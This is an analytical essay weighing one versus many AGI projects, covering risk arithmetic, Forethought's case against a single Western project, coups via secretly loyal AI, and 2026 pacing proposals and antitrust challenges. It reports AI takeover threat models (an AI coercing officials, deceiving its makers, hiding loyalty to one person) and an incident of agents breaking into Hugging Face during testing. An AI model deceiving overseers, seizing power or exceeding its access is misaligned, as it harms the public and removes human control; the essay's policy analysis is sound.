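
### Each project as another chance of disaster

Critics of plurality focus on how many systems might be dangerous rather than how many might be friendly. If each AGI project has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten projects carry about a 40% risk of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.95^10). They want the world to attempt as few projects as possible, inspect each AI closely, and use any aligned AI for safety research before building another.

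Both calculations can be right. Ten projects that each have a 95% chance of going well will almost certainly produce several aligned AIs, but they also have a 40% chance of producing at least one dangerous AI. The disagreement is about whether the aligned AIs could stop a dangerous one.

Suppose a dangerous AI always causes a catastrophe if it is the only AI, but aligned rivals sometimes stop it. Ten projects are then as safe as one if the aligned AIs stop about 90% of the dangerous ones. With two projects, they need to stop only about half. A second project is therefore much easier to justify than a tenth.

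The critics think defenders would usually fail. People die easily and have no backups. An AI might also gain control by threatening a few officials and their families. Assassins have killed four US presidents, but each time the vice-president took over and the government continued, so killing a leader may be much easier than taking over a country.

Defence is more promising when it is easy to copy. If one aligned AI finds a flaw in widely used software, its developer can send the fix to everyone within hours. Defence against an engineered virus is harder, because somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people while the virus spreads. Having more AI projects could therefore reduce the danger from cyberattacks but increase the danger from pandemics.

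The aligned AIs would also need to act in time and have enough resources. An aligned AI built three months before a dangerous one helps little if its owner spends those months selling commercial software instead of preparing a defence. If the only effective defence were to control who may train or run powerful AI, many independent projects could not provide it without handing authority to a central body.

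Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, models a similar trade-off in *The value of moral diversity*. Its model covers the people who hold power once advanced AI exists. A few are strongly committed to the right values, and a few "destroyers" would wipe out everything valuable if they could.

Suppose one person in 10,000 has the right commitment and one in a million is a destroyer. A group of 100 powerholders has a 1% chance of including anyone with the right commitment. A group of 10,000 has a 63% chance, with a 1% risk of including a destroyer. In a group of a million, the risk of a destroyer rises to 63%. Forethought also gets a best number near 10,000 from its own rough guesses if one destroyer can ruin everything, but it thinks that condition is somewhat unlikely to hold. In the model, powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen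 people do, but the heads of a few AI companies would be much more alike.

The risk from each project could also change with the number of projects. A careful developer might discover how to make AI reliably safe and share the method, or show that ordinary training produces deceptive AIs. The critics doubt that companies would give away such valuable knowledge. If such discoveries cut the risk from each of ten projects to 0.5%, the combined risk would be about 5%, the same as from one project with a 5% risk. If racing raised the risk from each project to 10%, the combined risk would be 65%.

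In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also argues that the risks of AI depend on how carefully developers train, test and inspect their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, so the odds are not fixed. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts, but does not show, that careful work will make the risks small. Amodei is right that the 5% is not fixed, but nobody knows how far care can reduce it.

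### Checks on power and resilience

Supporters of plurality favor a future in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and many people and AIs limit the damage that any of them can do. They contrast this with a future in which the most trustworthy people happen to build the first superintelligence and design it so well that nobody needs protection from it. They point out that some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from concentrated power, and they want strong evidence before the world gives up dispersed power in the case of AI.

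History gives good reason to fear a single controller, but it gives less support to unrestricted access. Successful plural societies have courts and police, and most do not let private citizens own nuclear weapons. They have also never faced a technology that let any one of millions of people kill everyone.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives more specific reasons to worry about a single project. An accident there could affect everything that depends on it, and thieves and extortionists would have an obvious target. So much power would attract ruthless people, who might be the most likely to end up running the project. One organisation would probably also find fewer faults in its AI than a whole industry and its users would, so the AI could deceive its makers more easily.

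The most alarming item on the list is a first strike. A nuclear-armed state that expected a rival's project to give the rival permanent control of the world might attack before the project finished, even if that expectation was wrong.

A single project could solve some of these problems by dividing itself up. The essay describes seL4, an operating-system core that gives each software component access only to what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one component cannot automatically reach the others. A project could likewise keep separate teams and separate copies of its models. But this would protect it mainly against accidents and outsiders, because whoever ran the project could remove the divisions.

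### The case for a single Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines proposals to merge all AGI development in the United States and allied countries. The strongest reason for a merger is that Western companies would no longer have to race one another. A company that delays a model for six months of safety tests may lose its customers to a competitor, but a single project would have no Western competitors.

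Forethought accepts that merging AI companies into a single project would reduce racing, but doubts it would do so by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, because it gives companies reasons to examine one another's products and to show that their own are more trustworthy.

The effect of merging US AI projects on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and pooling its companies' computing power extends the lead to a year. It could then spend up to a year on safety before China caught up. But if China merged its own projects in response and gained six months, the US lead would shrink back to six months. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic, and a government that had created it to beat China would find it politically difficult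 to stop.

Another argument for a single project is that it would be more secure, because it would have fewer systems to protect and closer access to government expertise. Suppose a single project has a 50% chance of having its model stolen. If there are three projects instead, each with an independent 33% chance, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 70%. Each of the three would have to cut its risk to about 21% for the overall risk to match the single project's.

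Forethought replies that a single project would attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. It might also employ so many people in so many buildings that it was no easier to protect. The US government could secure several projects or require them to meet strict standards. A merger would still probably make theft harder for most criminals, who would lack the resources to attack the merged project, but it might do less to stop theft by China.

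Several companies would take more work to inspect than a single project, because inspectors would have more training runs to follow. But each company's competitors would have the skill and a motive to report what the inspectors missed. With a single project, fewer independent experts could recognise a false claim, and the government would be supervising a project it relied on for military power and prestige.

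### The risk that the controllers seize power

Forethought objects to a merger mainly because the people in charge could use the project to take over the country. They might train an AI that appeared to serve the public but was secretly loyal to one person. If the army and the civil service relied on that AI, that person would need far fewer human supporters. Unlike the sixty conspirators in Bostrom's example, one person with obedient AIs would not have to worry about fellow conspirators.

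Having several projects would make a coup harder in two ways. Rivals with comparable AI could look for secret loyalties and help resist a coup. The public would also be less far behind the developers, because companies competing for customers have to sell access to strong models, while a single project could keep its best model for itself.

Having more AI projects does not remove the danger, since each one gives another group the opportunity to try. It lowers the overall risk if rivals reduce each group's chance of success by more than they increase the number of attempts. This seems likely with a few large projects that watch one another closely, but less likely if they share a supplier that could hide the same loyalty in all their models.

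A single project could have formal checks, such as rules against political lobbying and a duty to publish risk assessments. Forethought is unconvinced that these would hold once the project became very powerful. A monopoly's leaders can abandon a policy without the risk of losing customers to a rival.

Forethought concludes that a single project would probably be harmful overall, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain. It depends partly on Forethought's estimate that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who put that risk at 50% might reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship in return for less racing between projects.

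### A few trainers and many users

The number of organisations that train advanced AI doesn't have to match the number that use it. Forethought suggests several arrangements that combine features of one project and many:

| Arrangement | Who trains the most advanced models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One trainer, many sellers | One project, which has to share nearly its best models with companies that adapt and sell them | Every product inherits the same flaws |
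| Approved trainers | A few companies, which need a central body's permission to train much more capable models | The body could be careless or favour some companies |
| Compulsory sharing | Any company, but the leader must sell somewhat weaker models to its rivals | Dangerous abilities spread to more developers |
| International project | A group of governments | The members may disagree or leave |

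One version of compulsory sharing would require the leading developer to sell the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best model. Effective computation accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that it was growing about 13.5-fold a year, excluding improvements made after initial training, so a tenfold gap would equal ten to eleven months of progress. The leading developers are usually much closer together than that. The rule would therefore change little now, but it would limit a leader that later pulled far ahead.

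Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for such a project, and Forethought's researchers have also discussed a model based on Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites. The Intelsat model would treat AGI as shared commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. It could reassure countries that fear an American monopoly, but only if they believed the United States would not take the project over.

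A small number of approved trainers seems the most promising of these arrangements. Two or three projects can check one another, and defenders would have much less to do than with ten. The projects could still serve millions of users, although many products would share the same few base models. The approving body would hold a great deal of power, so courts and legislatures must be able to overrule it.

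Governments have already restrained several developers without merging them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and divided it into restricted tiers after US officials found similar capabilities in it. But controlling releases cannot prevent accidents during development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a body that approves releases would also need to supervise training and testing.

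### Slowing down together

In 2026 AI companies began to discuss slowing down together while remaining separate. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a July statement in which more than 1,200 of their employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories did not ask for an immediate pause, and they disagreed about what to build. One signatory from Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

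The companies face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, sets out his three steps:

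1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators lasting access to its systems and training, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits. A model that could attack software by itself, for example, might have to pass further tests before its developer continued.
3. Democratic governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian ones, with inspections to verify it.

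Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Evaluators inside every company would make an agreement easier to keep, because each company could check that its rivals were not secretly speeding up.

If joint pacing worked, it would weaken the best argument for merging the projects, because companies could compete without racing. But it might not make many projects as safe as one. If the extra time cut each project's risk from 5% to 1%, ten projects would still have a combined risk of nearly 10%, and a single project could use the extra time too. Pacing is therefore a better argument for keeping a few developers than for adding many more.

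Joint limits would also make the companies less independent. They would still own separate models, but they would make one of their most important decisions together.

US antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from making such decisions together. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement on the pace of development as a limit on output, and that a safety motive would probably not make an agreement legal if its only purpose was to restrict production. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research jointly and set their own timetables, but they would still be racing each other. Placing evaluators inside each company requires no agreement among competitors.

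Four subscribers to AI services have already sued, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They accept that AI development should slow down for safety, but say the companies are replacing individual accountability with collective restraint. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, especially when the company behind the proposal is winning it. These objections are strongest against a private agreement. A public body that set the limits, published its reasons and answered to the courts would meet many of them.

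Competition with China limits how long American companies could slow down by themselves. Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports tighter controls on advanced chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Chinese developers might slow down too if they had fewer new American models to learn from. Unless that happened or China chose to join, a slowdown of a year or more would use up the seven-month American lead that Epoch AI measured.
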